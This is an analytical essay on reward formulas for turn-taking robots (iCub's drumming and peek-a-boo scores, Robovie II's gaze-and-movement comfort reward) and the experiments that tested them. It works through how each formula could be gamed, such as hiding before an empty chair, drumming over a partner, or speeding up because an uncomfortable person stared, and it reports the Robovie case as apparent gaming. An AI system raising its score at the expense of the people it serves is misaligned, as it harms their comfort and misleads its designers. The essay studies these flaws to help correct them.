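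A milder fault of the formula is that it can credit the wrong action. The program adds the drumming score to the reward during every action except hiding. If the robot starts to wave just after a good drumming exchange, the window still holds nearly all of that exchange, so the wave earns nearly the same drumming score as the drumming did. Kaspar2 learned an unwanted head turn because praise came late, and a score with a four-second window can cause the same kind of mistake.

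### What limits nonstop drumming

If the person gives up and stops drumming, H falls to zero within four seconds and the score falls with it, so the robot can't keep scoring for long without a partner.

The way the score gets there is odd, though. Suppose the robot is drumming without a break while the person plays four beats, half a second apart, and then stops for good. The beats drop out of the window one at a time:

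| Time since the person's last beat | Beats still in the window | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 s | 4 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 to 3 s | 3 | 0.4625 |
| 3 to 3.5 s | 2 | 0.475 |
| 3.5 to 4 s | 1 | 0.4875 |
| More than 4 s | 0 | 0 |

The score rises slightly as the person's contribution fades, because fewer overlaps are left to cancel the robot's drumming. Seconds later the reward disappears, with no earlier drop to signal that the partner has lost interest. After that, the robot's method should gradually steer it away from drumming, since new experiences of drumming alone have low rewards.

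People kept drumming in the game that Kaspar dominated. They hit the drum about 117 times in three minutes, mostly over Kaspar's turns, compared with 113 and 112 times in the two games they preferred. That averages one beat every second and a half, so a history constraint with a four-second window would seldom have applied unless the beats came in clusters with long gaps between them. These were volunteers who had come to a short laboratory session to play drumming games, and people at home might well quit sooner. Still, the constraint responds only when the drumming stops, and people can keep drumming in a game they dislike.

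Attention probably does more to limit the problem. If the person looks at the robot's face the whole time, the fair exchange earns 1.30 and nonstop drumming over the same four beats earns 1.45, so the advantage of nonstop drumming shrinks from 50% to about 12%. Because the iCub draws its actions at random, as Kaspar2 did, a 12% difference would only weakly favor nonstop drumming. If people look away from a robot that won't let them play, the advantage disappears. But they might instead stare at it in annoyance, which would score as full attention.

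## The iCub peek-a-boo score: treating a lost face as a hidden face

The iCub's program registered drumming directly through an electronic drum, but it had no sensor that could detect hiding. When the camera in the robot's eye showed no face, the program treated the person as having covered their face with their hands. The second of the iCub's two game scores depends on that assumption.

The game also differed from Kaspar2's, in which only the robot hid. Babies at first just watch peek-a-boo, but as they get older they may take turns with the adult to hide. Broz and colleagues wanted the iCub to learn this turn-taking version, so the score had to cover the person's hiding as well as the robot's.

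A lost face is weak evidence of hiding, because the detector also loses people who turn round or leave, and it can miss a face in plain view. The iCub used a standard face detector from OpenCV, a free image-processing library. The detector searches a picture for the pattern of light and dark areas that a face usually makes, and it can easily lose a face that tilts or turns. The designers used how long the face was missing to try to tell hiding from these other causes.

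### The rule and its time limits

The score depends on three counts over the sliding window:

- F is the number of timesteps in which the camera shows no face and the robot is not hiding.
- R is the number of timesteps in which the robot is hiding.
- N is the total number of timesteps in the window, which is 40, as for drumming.

If F comes to more than 0.5 seconds and less than 2.5 seconds, which means 6 to 24 timesteps, the score is

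peek-a-boo score = (F + R) ÷ N

Otherwise the score is 0. Broz and colleagues explain that a shorter loss is probably a brief face detector error, while a longer one probably means the person is absent or has turned their face, and therefore their attention, away from the robot.

The lower limit also makes the reward depend on recent history, since the robot earns nothing for hiding unless the person seems to have hidden in the past four seconds.

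| What happens in the four-second window | F | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hides for 1 s, person hides for 1 s | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Robot hides for 1 s, person stays in view | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Person hides for 2.4 s, robot never hides | 24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Person hides for 2.5 s, robot never hides | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Person hides for 0.6 s, robot hides for 3.4 s | 6 | 34 | 1.00 |

Broz and colleagues wanted each game's score to reflect whether both partners are playing and waiting for each other, but the peek-a-boo formula checks only whether the person seems to be playing. A robot that does nothing while the person hides for 2.4 seconds scores higher than one that takes a fair turn, and a robot that hides for nearly the whole window scores highest.

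### Why there is no overlap penalty

Like Kaspar2, the iCub tends to lose the person's face when it hides, because its hands get in the way of its cameras. The camera image then looks much the same whether the person is hiding too or sitting and watching.

The designers therefore gave credit for the person's hiding only when the robot was not hiding. They did not penalize the two for hiding at the same time, because the program could not reliably detect it. Without that penalty, the peek-a-boo score, unlike the drumming score, can never be negative.

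Overlap still lowers the robot's score. Suppose the robot hides for 1 second and the person hides for 1.6 seconds. If they take turns, F is 16 and R is 10, and the score is 0.65. If the robot hides entirely within the person's hiding time, only 6 timesteps are left for F and the score is 0.40. If the two always hide at exactly the same time, F is 0 and so is the score. The formula scores these cases correctly without data on what the person does while the robot is hiding, because it counts each overlapping timestep once instead of twice.

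### What the formula rewards

The weak points below are inferences from the published formula. Broz and colleagues did not report that the iCub exploited any of them.

A timestep adds to the score if the robot is hiding, or if it is not hiding and finds no face. The only timesteps that add nothing are those in which the robot is not hiding and can see a face. As long as F is within its limits, the formula is therefore the same as

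peek-a-boo score = 1 − (timesteps face to face) ÷ N

The score is higher when the two players see less of each other. The point of peek-a-boo is the moment when the hands come down and the players look at each other, but each timestep they spend doing so lowers the robot's score by 0.025.

The worst consequence appears when the person leaves. The upper limit on F exists for this case, and if the robot does not hide, the score falls to 0 after 2.5 seconds and stays there. But timesteps in which the robot hides do not count towards F. If the robot hides for two seconds in every four, F is 20, which is within the limits. With nobody in view, every timestep without hiding counts towards F, so F + R is always 40 and the score is 1.0. Hiding for anywhere from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds per window gives the same result.

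The iCub could play peek-a-boo with an empty chair and earn the maximum score, which is twice what it earns from a fair exchange of one-second turns. Kaspar2, by contrast, gradually stopped moving when nobody was there. Broz and colleagues expected the iCub to give up peek-a-boo if its partner quit. The formula supports this if the partner stays in view, because F then drops to 0, but not if the partner walks away. Requiring the robot to have seen a face at least once in the window would fix this.

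The robot might also earn the score from a person who just sits still. The program uses the name of the robot's current action, not the position of its hands, to decide whether the robot is hiding. The hiding action appears to end with the hands still over the face, and a separate action lowers them. Until then, the program can mistake the robot's hands for the person's. The robot can prolong this by choosing to do nothing for a moment before it lowers its hands. Suppose the person sits still, the hiding action takes two seconds, and the hands block the view for another 0.6 seconds (both figures are invented). F is then 6, R is 20, and the score is 0.65.

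Detector faults can also raise the score. Broz and colleagues describe the limits as lengths of a single loss of the face, but their program adds up all the losses in the window, so six separate faults of one timestep each count as a hide. If a detector randomly missed a visible face one time in ten while the robot kept its hands down, about a fifth of the windows would contain six or more misses. At one miss in twenty, about one window in 70 would. Real faults tend to come in runs, so these figures are only a rough guide. Six faults alone earn just 0.15, but they also allow the robot to earn credit for its own hiding.

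Adding up face losses can also penalize a keen player. Two hides of 1.3 seconds each within four seconds bring F to 26 and the score to 0.

A person who gets up and leaves produces a rising reward for about two seconds. If the robot has not been hiding, the score is 0.15 once the face has been missing for 0.6 seconds, climbs to 0.60 at 2.4 seconds, and then drops to 0. Whatever the robot was doing at the time is rewarded. Looking down could have the same effect, and the person had reason to look down because their drum was on the table in front of them, so the robot could earn a peek-a-boo score when the person was drumming.

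A short window makes these problems worse. Broz and colleagues also tried a one-second window for comparison. It holds only ten timesteps, so if they left the limits unchanged, F could never reach the upper one. An absent person would then score 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 for as long as they stayed away, even if the robot never hid.

### The attention score when a face is covered

The attention score comes from the person's gaze tracker, but it also depends on face detection. The program uses the same kind of detector to find the robot's face in the headset's image and draws a box around it. Attention is 1 only if the person's gaze falls inside the box.

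When the robot covers its face, the detector probably finds no face to put a box around. Someone watching the robot's hands and waiting for them to come down would then get the same 0 as someone looking out of the window. When the person hides, their hands probably block the headset's view. The attention score is therefore likely to drop to 0 whenever either partner hides, however absorbed the person is.

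With attention added, the robot can get as much reward from staying still while a person stares at it as from playing peek-a-boo. Suppose they play a steady game in which the robot hides for a second, the two look at each other for a second, the person hides for a second, and they look at each other for another second. The peek-a-boo score is 0.5 throughout. Adding attention makes the reward 0.5 while either partner hides and 1.5 while they look at each other, for an average of 1.0. A motionless robot also gets 1.0 at every timestep if the person stares at it.

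On average, then, peek-a-boo earns the robot no more reward than being stared at. The iCub's learning method may still favour the game, because the game's reward has higher peaks and the version of the method on Kaspar2 scored an action by the highest reward in the seconds after it. A method that added up the rewards would not favour the game.

### Better face detectors and the iCub's rule

Face detectors have improved a lot since the iCub experiment. *Facial Expression Recognition System Using DNN Accelerator with Multi-threading on FPGA* (2025) compared a detector of the iCub's type with a neural network on 205 images containing 473 faces, some of them partly covered or seen from the side. The older type had an average precision of 0.531 and the neural network 0.917, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means finding most of the faces with few false alarms. The iCub's detector presumably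 did better than 0.531 suggests, because its task was much easier: the robot's partner sat about a metre away and mostly faced it. Still, Lu, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Engagement Detection for Human–Robot Interaction in Complex Environments*, replaced an OpenCV detector of this type in their own robot because of its low accuracy.

A better detector would cause fewer false hides, but it could also break the iCub's rule, which only works if the detector loses a face when the person covers it. Some modern detectors are good at finding partly covered faces, and one that could recognize a face behind spread fingers would leave the robot with no sign that the person was hiding.

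It would be safer to look for the person separately from the face. In *Face versus Body Tracking for Human–Robot Interaction*, Wenninger and Skantze (2026) tested how well programs can follow people by face and by body. They recorded about 30 minutes of video of 16 people through the camera of a Furhat, a robot head made for face-to-face conversation. In some scenes, people hid behind their hands, a phone or a laptop and occasionally peeked out. The researchers counted identity switches, which happen when the program loses track of someone and labels them as a different person.

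| Set-up | Switches when following faces | Switches when following bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 141 | 78 |
| Hand-corrected outlines | 128 | 71 |
| Hand-corrected outlines, longer memory | 102 | 54 |
| Hand-corrected outlines, longer memory, matching by appearance | 188 | 25 |

Hand-corrected outlines, which stand in for a nearly perfect detector, removed only 13 of the 141 switches for faces. Most of the switches came from errors in linking a face in one frame to the same face in later frames. Matching by appearance improved the tracking of bodies, since clothes look much the same from moment to moment, but it made the tracking of faces worse. Wenninger and Skantze attribute this to extreme head angles and to hands or phones in front of the face.

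In the scenes where people hid their faces, the program scored 98.6 out of 100 for tracking bodies and 90.9 for faces on a combined measure of accuracy, using hand-corrected outlines and the longer memory. This is weak evidence that bodies are easier to track, because those scenes lasted only 81 seconds in total and contained just two identity switches for faces and none for bodies. When people crossed in front of each other, the program sometimes swapped their bodies but not their faces.

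With a single partner, the iCub would have little need to tell people apart, but body tracking would let it distinguish a hidden face from an absent partner. To distinguish hiding from turning away, it could look for hands. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) describes a tutoring program that similarly uses a hand detector to notice when a hand covers part of the student's face, and marks the readings from that part as unreliable. The program then sets those readings to zero, which is also the value for a facial muscle that isn't moving, so any later step that doesn't check the mark will mistake a covered muscle for a still one.

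Occlusion also affects programs that rely on seeing hands. In *SocioGesture* (2026), a system that recognizes people's gestures for a robot was 96.6% accurate with a clear view and 31.8% accurate with the hands occluded. Training it for occlusion raised its accuracy on occluded hands to 84.9% and barely changed its accuracy with a clear view. This suggests that designers should train for covered faces and hands from the start instead of treating them as rare accidents.

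None of this stops the iCub's hands from blocking its view when it hides its face. Furhat doesn't have this problem because it has no arms and its camera is in its stand. The simplest remedy for the iCub would be a second camera on its chest or on the table. The robot could then see its partner while hiding, and the designers could add the overlap penalty that they had to leave out.

### Letting a program learn what a missing face means

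The iCub's designers decided in advance that a missing face meant hiding. *PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026) estimates engagement from videos of people's faces without assuming what a missing face means. It takes 16 frames from each clip and, where the detector finds no face, puts in a blank image instead of dropping the frame. A neural network then learns from clips that people have labelled whether the blanks are related to engagement.

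On a set of clips with four levels of engagement, this helped most where faces were missing most often. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.0% on those clips, but by only 0.4 percentage points on the clips with the fewest missing faces. Vedernikov warns that the network may have learned patterns specific to one face detector as well as how people behave. The clips also did not come from robots playing games. In peek-a-boo a missing face often means the person is playing keenly, while in a video call it may well mean the opposite, so a robot would need labelled examples from its own game.

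### Measuring gaze without a headset

Designers can't expect people to wear a gaze tracker outside the laboratory. Cheng and Hindriks (2026), in *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras*, used only the robot's built-in camera to judge whether a person was looking at a tablet, at the robot's face or elsewhere. People tend to look up at the robot when they finish a task, and the system used this to detect finished tasks with 77.6% accuracy. It responded slightly more slowly than a button-based system, but people found it more comfortable and natural.

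Detecting whether someone is looking at a tablet or a face is easier than detecting whether they are looking at a face or just past it. *Gaze4HRI* (Sezer, Küçük and colleagues, 2026) tested five gaze-estimation methods on 52 people with a camera mounted on a robot arm. When people looked straight at the camera, the best method was off by about 5.3 degrees on average. Seen from a metre away, the edge of a robot face 15 cm wide is 4.3 degrees from its centre. A person looking the robot in the eye would therefore often get an attention score of 0 under the iCub's rule.

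The error was much larger when people looked steeply down, because their eyelids covered their eyes. The best method overall had an error of 6.85 degrees for targets on the far side of a table and 14.95 degrees for those nearest the person. All the methods had this weakness, and Sezer and colleagues suggest adding a second camera below eye level. A drum on a table draws the eyes to the area near the person, where the error was largest.

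How much covering a face affects gaze estimation depends on which part is covered. In *LISA* (2026), a study of drivers, a face mask raised the average gaze error only from 6.92 to 7.54 degrees, since a mask leaves the eyes visible. *FlexGaze* (2026) estimates gaze from an image of the whole head, so it can still produce an estimate when a detector finds no face. But when a person's hands cover their eyes, any camera-based estimate must rely almost entirely on the direction of the head.

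A wrong reading can also change the person's behaviour. Leichert, Koke and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops*, tested an on-screen character that gave people with intellectual disabilities points for paying attention to maths problems, as judged by a webcam. The designers had set the program to ignore downward glances, because people had to look at the keyboard to type their answers. One participant still got wrong feedback while looking down at the keys, and at first seemed irritated. After several such errors, the participant began to look less at the keyboard and more at the screen. Leichert and colleagues take this as a sign that the system's rules were easy to learn. But the participant had been working on the problem all along, and had learned where to look to be scored as attentive.

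## The iCub experiment: what the history-based scores taught the robot

The formulas for drumming and peek-a-boo have gaps on paper, but a flawed reward can still teach a robot the right thing. Broz and colleagues had the iCub play both games with a person under three versions of its reward:

- With no memory, the reward was the attention score alone.
- With a 4-second window, the reward was attention plus the two game scores.
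- With a 1-second window, the reward had the same three parts, but the game scores covered only the last second.

The researchers expected the memory to help with turn-taking in general and to be necessary for the more complex game. They also expected one second to be too short for both games.

The iCub played five trials with each version. A trial ended when the robot had learned both games or after ten minutes. The same trained experimenter was the partner in all 15 trials.

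### Judging success from video

Broz and colleagues counted a game as learned once the robot and the person had taken three consecutive turns each. If the robot did something that wasn't part of the game, the count went back to zero. They chose three because a robot that reached it usually kept playing for as long as its partner rewarded it, and could return to the game later.

The researchers counted the turns by hand from video and did not use the reward to judge whether a trial succeeded. A robot that drummed without stopping could have earned a high drumming score and still failed. In the earlier work with Aibo, Mirza and colleagues did use the reward to judge success. They counted a sequence as peek-a-boo if the robot lost and regained a face and its reward reached the maximum, so a wave that jolted the camera also counted.

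Three turns in a row are also very unlikely to happen by luck. If the robot picked at random from its ten actions other than pausing, the chance that its next six actions would be three rounds of hiding and returning to the home position would be one in a million. Kaspar2 could pass its test by choosing the right action a little more than 10% of the time.

The video coding could still have been stricter. Broz and colleagues don't mention a second coder or say whether the coder knew which version of the reward was running.

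### Results

| Reward | Learned peek-a-boo | Learned drumming |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 5 of 5 trials | 0 of 5 |
| Attention and game scores, 1-second window | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Attention and game scores, 4-second window | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The researchers also timed the learning, from the robot's first hide or first drum hit to the end of the third turn. Peek-a-boo took less than 80 seconds in every successful trial. The average hardly differed between versions, and the robot that relied only on attention was about 5 seconds faster than the one with the 4-second window, a difference that chance could easily explain. For drumming, the robot with the 1-second window took about 178 seconds longer on average than the one with the 4-second window.

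Broz and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to their complexity. A turn of peek-a-boo takes two actions, while a turn of drumming takes at least three. If the robot chose at random, again leaving out pauses, a given action would begin a complete turn of peek-a-boo about once in 100 times and a complete turn of drumming about once in 450. At two seconds per action (an invented figure), a ten-minute trial has room for only 300 actions. To learn drumming in that time, the robot probably needs some reward for parts of a turn before it has produced a whole one.

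The results contain no evidence that the robot learned anything from the peek-a-boo score. The experimenter could teach the game just by looking at the robot's face at the right moments, much as Kaspar2's trainer did by calling out.

The peek-a-boo score may not have registered every hide. RobotCub's *Imitation and Communication for the iCub* describes an updated program that finds the partner's face once and then follows it by color, because this copes better with partly covered faces. Hands in front of the face may be much the same color, so the program could miss a hide. Broz and colleagues don't say whether they used color tracking in the experiment.

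### How strong the statistics are

With five trials per version, luck could explain much of the difference between versions. Broz and colleagues compared the success counts with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the successes so unevenly. When they compared drumming with the 4-second window and with no memory, four of the ten trials succeeded, all with the 4-second window. There are 210 ways to pick four trials out of ten, and in five of them all four come from the 4-second group, so the probability is 5 ÷ 210, or 0.024.

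This matches the reported value of 0.02, which is one-sided because it doesn't include the possibility that the robot without memory did better. Including that possibility doubles the value to 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction.

Another reported p-value looks like a small mistake. For four successes against three, the paper gives 0.42, which is the probability of getting exactly this split. The test should also include more uneven splits, which makes the correct p-value 0.5 one-sided and 1 two-sided. With any of these values, the success counts give no evidence that the 4-second window was better than the 1-second window.

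The evidence for a difference between the windows therefore comes from the learning times. The researchers used a permutation test, which shuffles the times between the two groups and checks how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. They had four times from one group and three from the other, which allows only 35 possible divisions, so the reported p-value of about 0.05 means that the real division was probably among the two most extreme. The comparison also leaves out the three trials in which the robot never learned drumming, two of them with the short window, so it may understate the gap.

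The paper reports seven tests. Two were significant, but both were close to the threshold, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

### What the robot without memory was missing

Broz and colleagues conclude that the short-term memory was necessary for learning to drum. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the memory module also computes the drumming score. Without it, the robot could still detect the person's beats but received no reward for drumming. Its stored experiences also lacked the two game scores.

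A fairer test would keep a reward for drumming and remove only the memory. The published formula allows this if the window is set to a single timestep. The score is then 0.5 when the person hits the drum while the robot is not drumming and 0 otherwise, apart from the penalty for hiding. This would still reward the robot for stopping to let its partner play, so the iCub might have learned drumming from it.

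The paper also claims, more narrowly, that attention alone was not enough for the experimenter to teach drumming. The results support this claim better, since the same person taught peek-a-boo by attention alone in all five trials. But a method that works one time in three would still fail five times in a row about 13% of the time.

Comparing the two windows tests memory more cleanly, because both robots had the same kinds of reward and the same inputs. But the 1-second window may also have removed the upper time limit on a lost face. If so, the robot could earn more when a partner looked down at the drum and was wrongly scored as hiding than it ever could from drumming. Some of the slower learning might come from this rather than from the shorter memory of the drumming.

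### How long the window should be

Broz and colleagues suggest that the short window slowed learning because it held less information about changes of turn. Their formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot drums for two seconds, the person answers with four beats half a second apart, and the two keep alternating. The scores below are calculated from the formula, not taken from the experiment.

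| Moment in the game | Score, 4-second window | Score, 1-second window |
|---|---|---|
| First half second of the robot's turn | 0.30 | 0.10, rising to 0.30 |
| Rest of the robot's turn | 0.30 | 0 |
| The person's first beat | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| End of the person's turn | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Any four seconds of this game contain one full exchange, so the long window gives a steady score. With the short window, the person's last beat drops out half a second into the robot's turn. The history constraint then sets the drumming score to zero, so the robot gets no reward from it for the remaining three quarters of its drumming. But the score jumps when the person replies. If the iCub rated an action by the best reward in the seconds that followed, as Kaspar2 did, that jump could still give the drumming some credit, which may be why the robot learned the game in three trials despite the zero scores.

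In this example, the window has to be at least 2.5 seconds long to cover the robot's whole turn and the person's last beat before it. Making it much longer has a cost, because the history constraint lets a single beat count for as long as it stays in the window. If the robot drums without a break and the person has played one beat, the score is

½ × (1 − 1 ÷ N)

where N is the number of timesteps in the window. With a 1-second window the robot earns 0.45 for one second after the beat. With four seconds it earns 0.4875 for four seconds, and with ten it would earn 0.495 for ten. A person who taps the drum once and gives up would keep a ten-second robot in reward for long enough to strengthen the habit of drumming at nobody.

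Even with a short window, the robot scores higher by drumming over its partner. If the person plays the same four beats and the robot never pauses, the robot averages 0.26 with the 1-second window, compared with 0.125 for the fair game. With the 4-second window the figures are 0.45 and 0.30, so the relative advantage of nonstop drumming is larger with the short window.

The length of the robot's stored experiences also matters. The iCub's were two seconds long in all three versions. Mirza and colleagues had tested lengths of about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 seconds with Aibo, in six trials each. Aibo produced peek-a-boo by hiding in 9 of the 12 trials with the two shortest lengths, but in only 3 of the 18 with the longer ones. The researchers hypothesized that a very short experience holds too little to compare, while in a very long one the interesting part gets lost. They also noted that the best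 lengths were close to the duration of a single action, which was at most two seconds.

Broz and colleagues recommend computing the scores over a window that is longer than the experiences and fits the duration of the partner's actions. This is sensible, but they tried only two windows, one shorter than an experience and one twice as long. According to RobotCub, the user can set the window to any length, so testing three or eight seconds would have required more trials but no new program.

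### One skilled partner

Broz and colleagues chose an expert partner to keep the partner from improving between trials and to see differences between the games rather than between people's styles of play. They also argue that success with an expert shows what the robot can do in principle, and that a robot that fails with an expert is unlikely to succeed with a beginner.

The last argument works better for failure than for success. An expert knows when to look at the robot and how long to wait. RobotCub's updated program also changes the iCub's facial expression to reflect its current reward, so an expert could probably see how well an exchange had scored and adjust. A beginner might reward the wrong action or play over the robot. Broz and colleagues describe the experiment as groundwork for studies with larger groups.

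By RobotCub's count, 116 ordinary players had taken part in the research group's drumming studies with the non-learning Kaspar. In one study, 66 children played with Kaspar when it was in the room, when it was hidden and they could only hear it, and when they saw it on live video. They drummed and took turns better when the robot was in front of them, particularly when it also made head gestures. A drumming score could therefore change with the setting even if the robot's skill stayed the same.

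The trials were also short, and the most successful were the shortest, because a trial ended once the robot had learned both games. After that point, the formula would have given the robot a higher score for drumming longer and leaving its partner less room to play. It is unknown whether the robot would have gradually started doing this over an hour of play.

Broz and colleagues also don't report how the scores compared with the quality of the play. They had the robot's logs and the hand-coded video, so they could have checked whether the drumming score was high during good turns and low during bad ones. The experiment shows that an expert could use the whole reward to teach turn-taking, but not that a high score meant good turn-taking.

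### Letting statistics choose the signals

The designers decided in advance which sensors to compare, such as the electronic drum and the robot's own drum-hitting action. For future work, Broz and colleagues propose that the robot should find the relevant signals itself. They had already suggested in 2009 that statistical methods could discover which sensor data streams are associated and predict one another. Such methods might find cues specific to one game as well as cues that apply to turn-taking in general.

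The method would save engineers from writing a new formula for every game, but a strong association may have nothing to do with engagement. A program searching for signals that predict each other would probably find early on that the iCub loses sight of the person's face when it hides its own. Someone would still have to decide which associations are worth rewarding.

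## Robovie II: reading comfort from gaze and movement

Robovie II's designers chose the signals for its reward partly by statistics. They based the reward on measurements of where people look and how much they move when they like a robot.

Robovie II is a wheeled robot about a metre tall, with two arms and a camera in each eye. In *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008) had it learn how close to stand to each person, how much to look at them, and how fast to move. A patent from ATR (2013), the Japanese research institute that developed the robot, describes the same experiment. The reward is a proxy for comfort, which is narrower than engagement, since an argument can be engaging but uncomfortable.

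### What people do when they like a robot

The measurements came from an earlier Robovie. In *Numerical Analysis of Body Movements on Human-Robot Interaction*, Kanda, Imai and colleagues (2003) had 26 students spend ten minutes each with the robot while a motion capture system tracked reflective markers on both. The students then rated the robot on five scales, such as kind or frightening, and the researchers compared the average rating with what each student had done.

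| Measure | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|
| Time in eye contact | 0.57 |
| Time moving arms in step with the robot | 0.54 |
| Number of touches | 0.21 |
| Distance the hands moved | 0.01 |
| Distance from the robot | −0.04 |
| Distance walked | −0.32 |

With 26 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 in either direction to count as significant. Eye contact is well above that threshold. Walking around falls just short of it, yet it became half of Robovie II's reward. The new formula left out arm movements in step with the robot, which correlated much more strongly with the rating than walking around did. These movements may have been too rare to learn from, since the students averaged only 8 seconds of them in ten minutes.

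A bigger problem with using these figures as a reward is that they compare different people, while a learning robot has to interpret changes in one person's behaviour. Students who scored as socially outgoing on a personality test walked around less (a correlation of −0.43) and rated the robot higher (0.51). So some of the link between standing still and liking the robot may be due to personality.

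ATR's patent also gives a common-sense argument. People step back when someone comes too close and look away when someone stares at them, mostly without thinking about it. They may also look elsewhere when a partner moves so slowly that they get bored, or so fast that they can't follow.

### The formula

Robovie II computed its reward after each behaviour, such as a handshake, which took about ten seconds:

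reward = −0.2 × (millimetres the person moved) + 500 × (share of the time the person faced the robot)

Twelve cameras around the room tracked markers on the person's forehead and shoulders to within about a millimetre. The program smoothed out small, quick swaying so that it would not add to the distance. "Gaze" in this experiment meant the direction of the head, regardless of where the eyes pointed. A person counted as looking at the robot if their face pointed within 10 degrees of the robot's face, or about 18 cm to any side at a distance of one metre.

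Mitsunaga and colleagues used a prestudy to help set the two weights. By ATR's account, the program normalises both measures and then weights them equally for simplicity. The 2003 figures suggest that the balance is about equal. Scaled down to ten seconds, a typical difference between two students would be worth 57 points for distance walked and 52 for eye contact. But when Kanda and colleagues fitted an equation to predict the ratings from all their measures, eye contact got about twice the weight of walking. Robovie II's formula therefore seems to penalise movement more than those ratings would justify, although the two studies measured gaze a little differently.

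Here are some invented cases:

| What the person does in ten seconds | Movement | Facing the robot | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and shifts about a little | 500 mm | 80% | −100 + 400 = 300 |
| Walks up for a hug, watching the robot | 1,000 mm | 100% | −200 + 500 = 300 |
| Backs away, watching the robot | 300 mm | 100% | −60 + 500 = 440 |
| Stands frozen and stares | 0 mm | 100% | 0 + 500 = 500 |

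The robot receives the maximum reward, 500, when a person stands completely still and stares at it. It also receives a far higher reward when someone backs away while watching it than when someone is chatting happily. The formula counts how far people move but ignores the direction, so a step towards the robot lowers the reward as much as a step away.

### Ten tries, then a step

The robot had ten behaviours, including a hug, a handshake, rock-paper-scissors and a short thank-you speech. It learned six settings that controlled how it performed them:

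| Setting | Starting value | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate distance (used for a hug) | 50 cm | 15 cm |
| Personal distance (used for a handshake) | 80 cm | 15 cm |
| Social distance (used for the speech) | 100 cm | 15 cm |
| Share of the time the robot looks at the person's face | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Wait between speaking and moving | 0.17 s | 0.3 s |
| Speed of movement | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The learning method, policy gradient reinforcement learning, is the one that Tapus and Matarić used for a robot in stroke therapy. It keeps no table of estimates. It starts from the current settings and looks for a nearby change that raises the reward:

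1. The program makes ten variations of the current settings. In each one, it randomly raises each setting by one step, lowers it by one step or leaves it alone.
2. The robot performs one behaviour with each variation and records the reward.
3. For each setting, the program averages the rewards from the tries with a higher value, the same value and a lower value. If the same value did best, the setting stays put. Otherwise the program subtracts the "lower" average from the "higher" one.
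4. It scales all these differences together so that the overall change has a fixed size, and then moves the settings.

Suppose four of the settings did best unchanged, and the other two came out like this:

| Setting | Lower | Same | Higher | Higher minus lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal distance | 310 | 280 | 250 | −60 |
| Speed | 220 | 260 | 300 | 80 |

The combined size of the two differences is √(60² + 80²) = 100. Dividing each difference by 100 gives −0.6 and 0.8. If the fixed size is one step, the robot moves 0.6 × 15 = 9 cm closer and raises its speed from 1.0 to 1.08. Then it makes ten new variations and repeats the process.

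The researchers chose this method because ten tries take less than two minutes, while Q-learning would have required far more patience from participants. The averages are very noisy because each uses only three or four tries. The robot also picks its behaviours at random, so a setting can look bad just because it coincided with a hug that made the person walk. Each behaviour uses only one of the three distances, so most tries give the robot no information about the other two.

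ATR reports that when a person knew the formula and consistently acted in line with it, the settings reached good values after four or five updates. With ordinary people this took about ten updates, and some settings still hadn't reached good values after 15 or 20. ATR attributes this partly to people not moving the same way every time.

### What the robot learned

Fifteen people each spent about half an hour with the robot. The researchers told them only to relax, act naturally and stay within range of the cameras. They aborted three of the runs and analysed the other 12.

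Afterwards the researchers measured each person's preferences. For the distances, the person stood where it felt right, and the researchers then moved the robot closer and further away until the distance felt wrong. For the other settings, the person watched a low, a medium and a high version and chose between them.

Depending on the setting, the robot ended in the acceptable or preferred range for 5 to 10 of the 12 people. But the average gap between the settings and people's preferences did not change significantly over the session.

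One reason is that the robot's settings had little room to improve. ATR notes that the starting values were already fairly close to what people wanted. The acceptable ranges could also be wide, around 75 cm for the social distance, so a setting could vary within its range without the robot learning anything. ATR is more positive, and says that for most of the 12 participants the settings converged on suitable values within 15 to 20 minutes. But there was no comparison robot that kept its starting settings, so it is hard to tell how many of those successes came from learning.

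What people said about the robot is also mixed. ATR sorts the 12 into groups, which come to this:

| Final settings compared with the person's preferences | The person's opinion | People |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Good | 3 |
| Some far off | Good | 2 |
| Close | Unhappy with some settings | 1 |
| Some far off | Unhappy with some settings | 5 |
| Most far off | Felt that the robot disliked them | 1 |

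The three clear successes enjoyed themselves and treated the robot much as they would treat a person. Subject 9, the one clear failure, felt that Robovie disliked them and tried to behave normally. The researchers saw no great problem while watching the session, and suspect that subject 9 did not react openly to the robot.

### The people who stood still

The three people in the aborted runs didn't move or look away, however badly the robot behaved. Their discomfort showed in their faces and in what they said to the robot or the experimenter. The formula used neither speech nor facial expressions, so it would have given them close to the maximum score of 500 throughout.

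This is a misreading, and it affected one person in five. Besides leaving the robot stuck, it would make the robot adjust its behavior in response to random noise when a person stands very still. This is because the program scales every update to a fixed size, however small the differences in reward. If the differences in the example above had been −0.6 and 0.8 points instead of −60 and 80, the robot would still have moved 9 cm closer and sped up by the same amount.

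One of the 12 had a milder version of the problem. Subject 1 behaved almost the same at every intimate distance, and the robot settled at one that subject 1 found unacceptable.

The case of subject 3 is worse because the reward favored the wrong behavior. According to ATR, subject 3 tended to stare at the robot when it moved too fast. Staring raised the reward, so the robot sped up well past the speed that subject 3 preferred. Subject 3 complained about the speed afterwards. If this explanation is right, this is gaming as well as misreading, because the robot raised its score by making the person less comfortable. The imaginary drumming robot did the same when it startled people with a loud roll.

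Subject 3's intimate distance also fell from 50 cm to 15 cm, measured forehead to forehead. This was the lowest value the program allowed, a limit the designers had added to keep the robot from touching anyone. Such a limit is useful because it works whether or not the reward makes sense.

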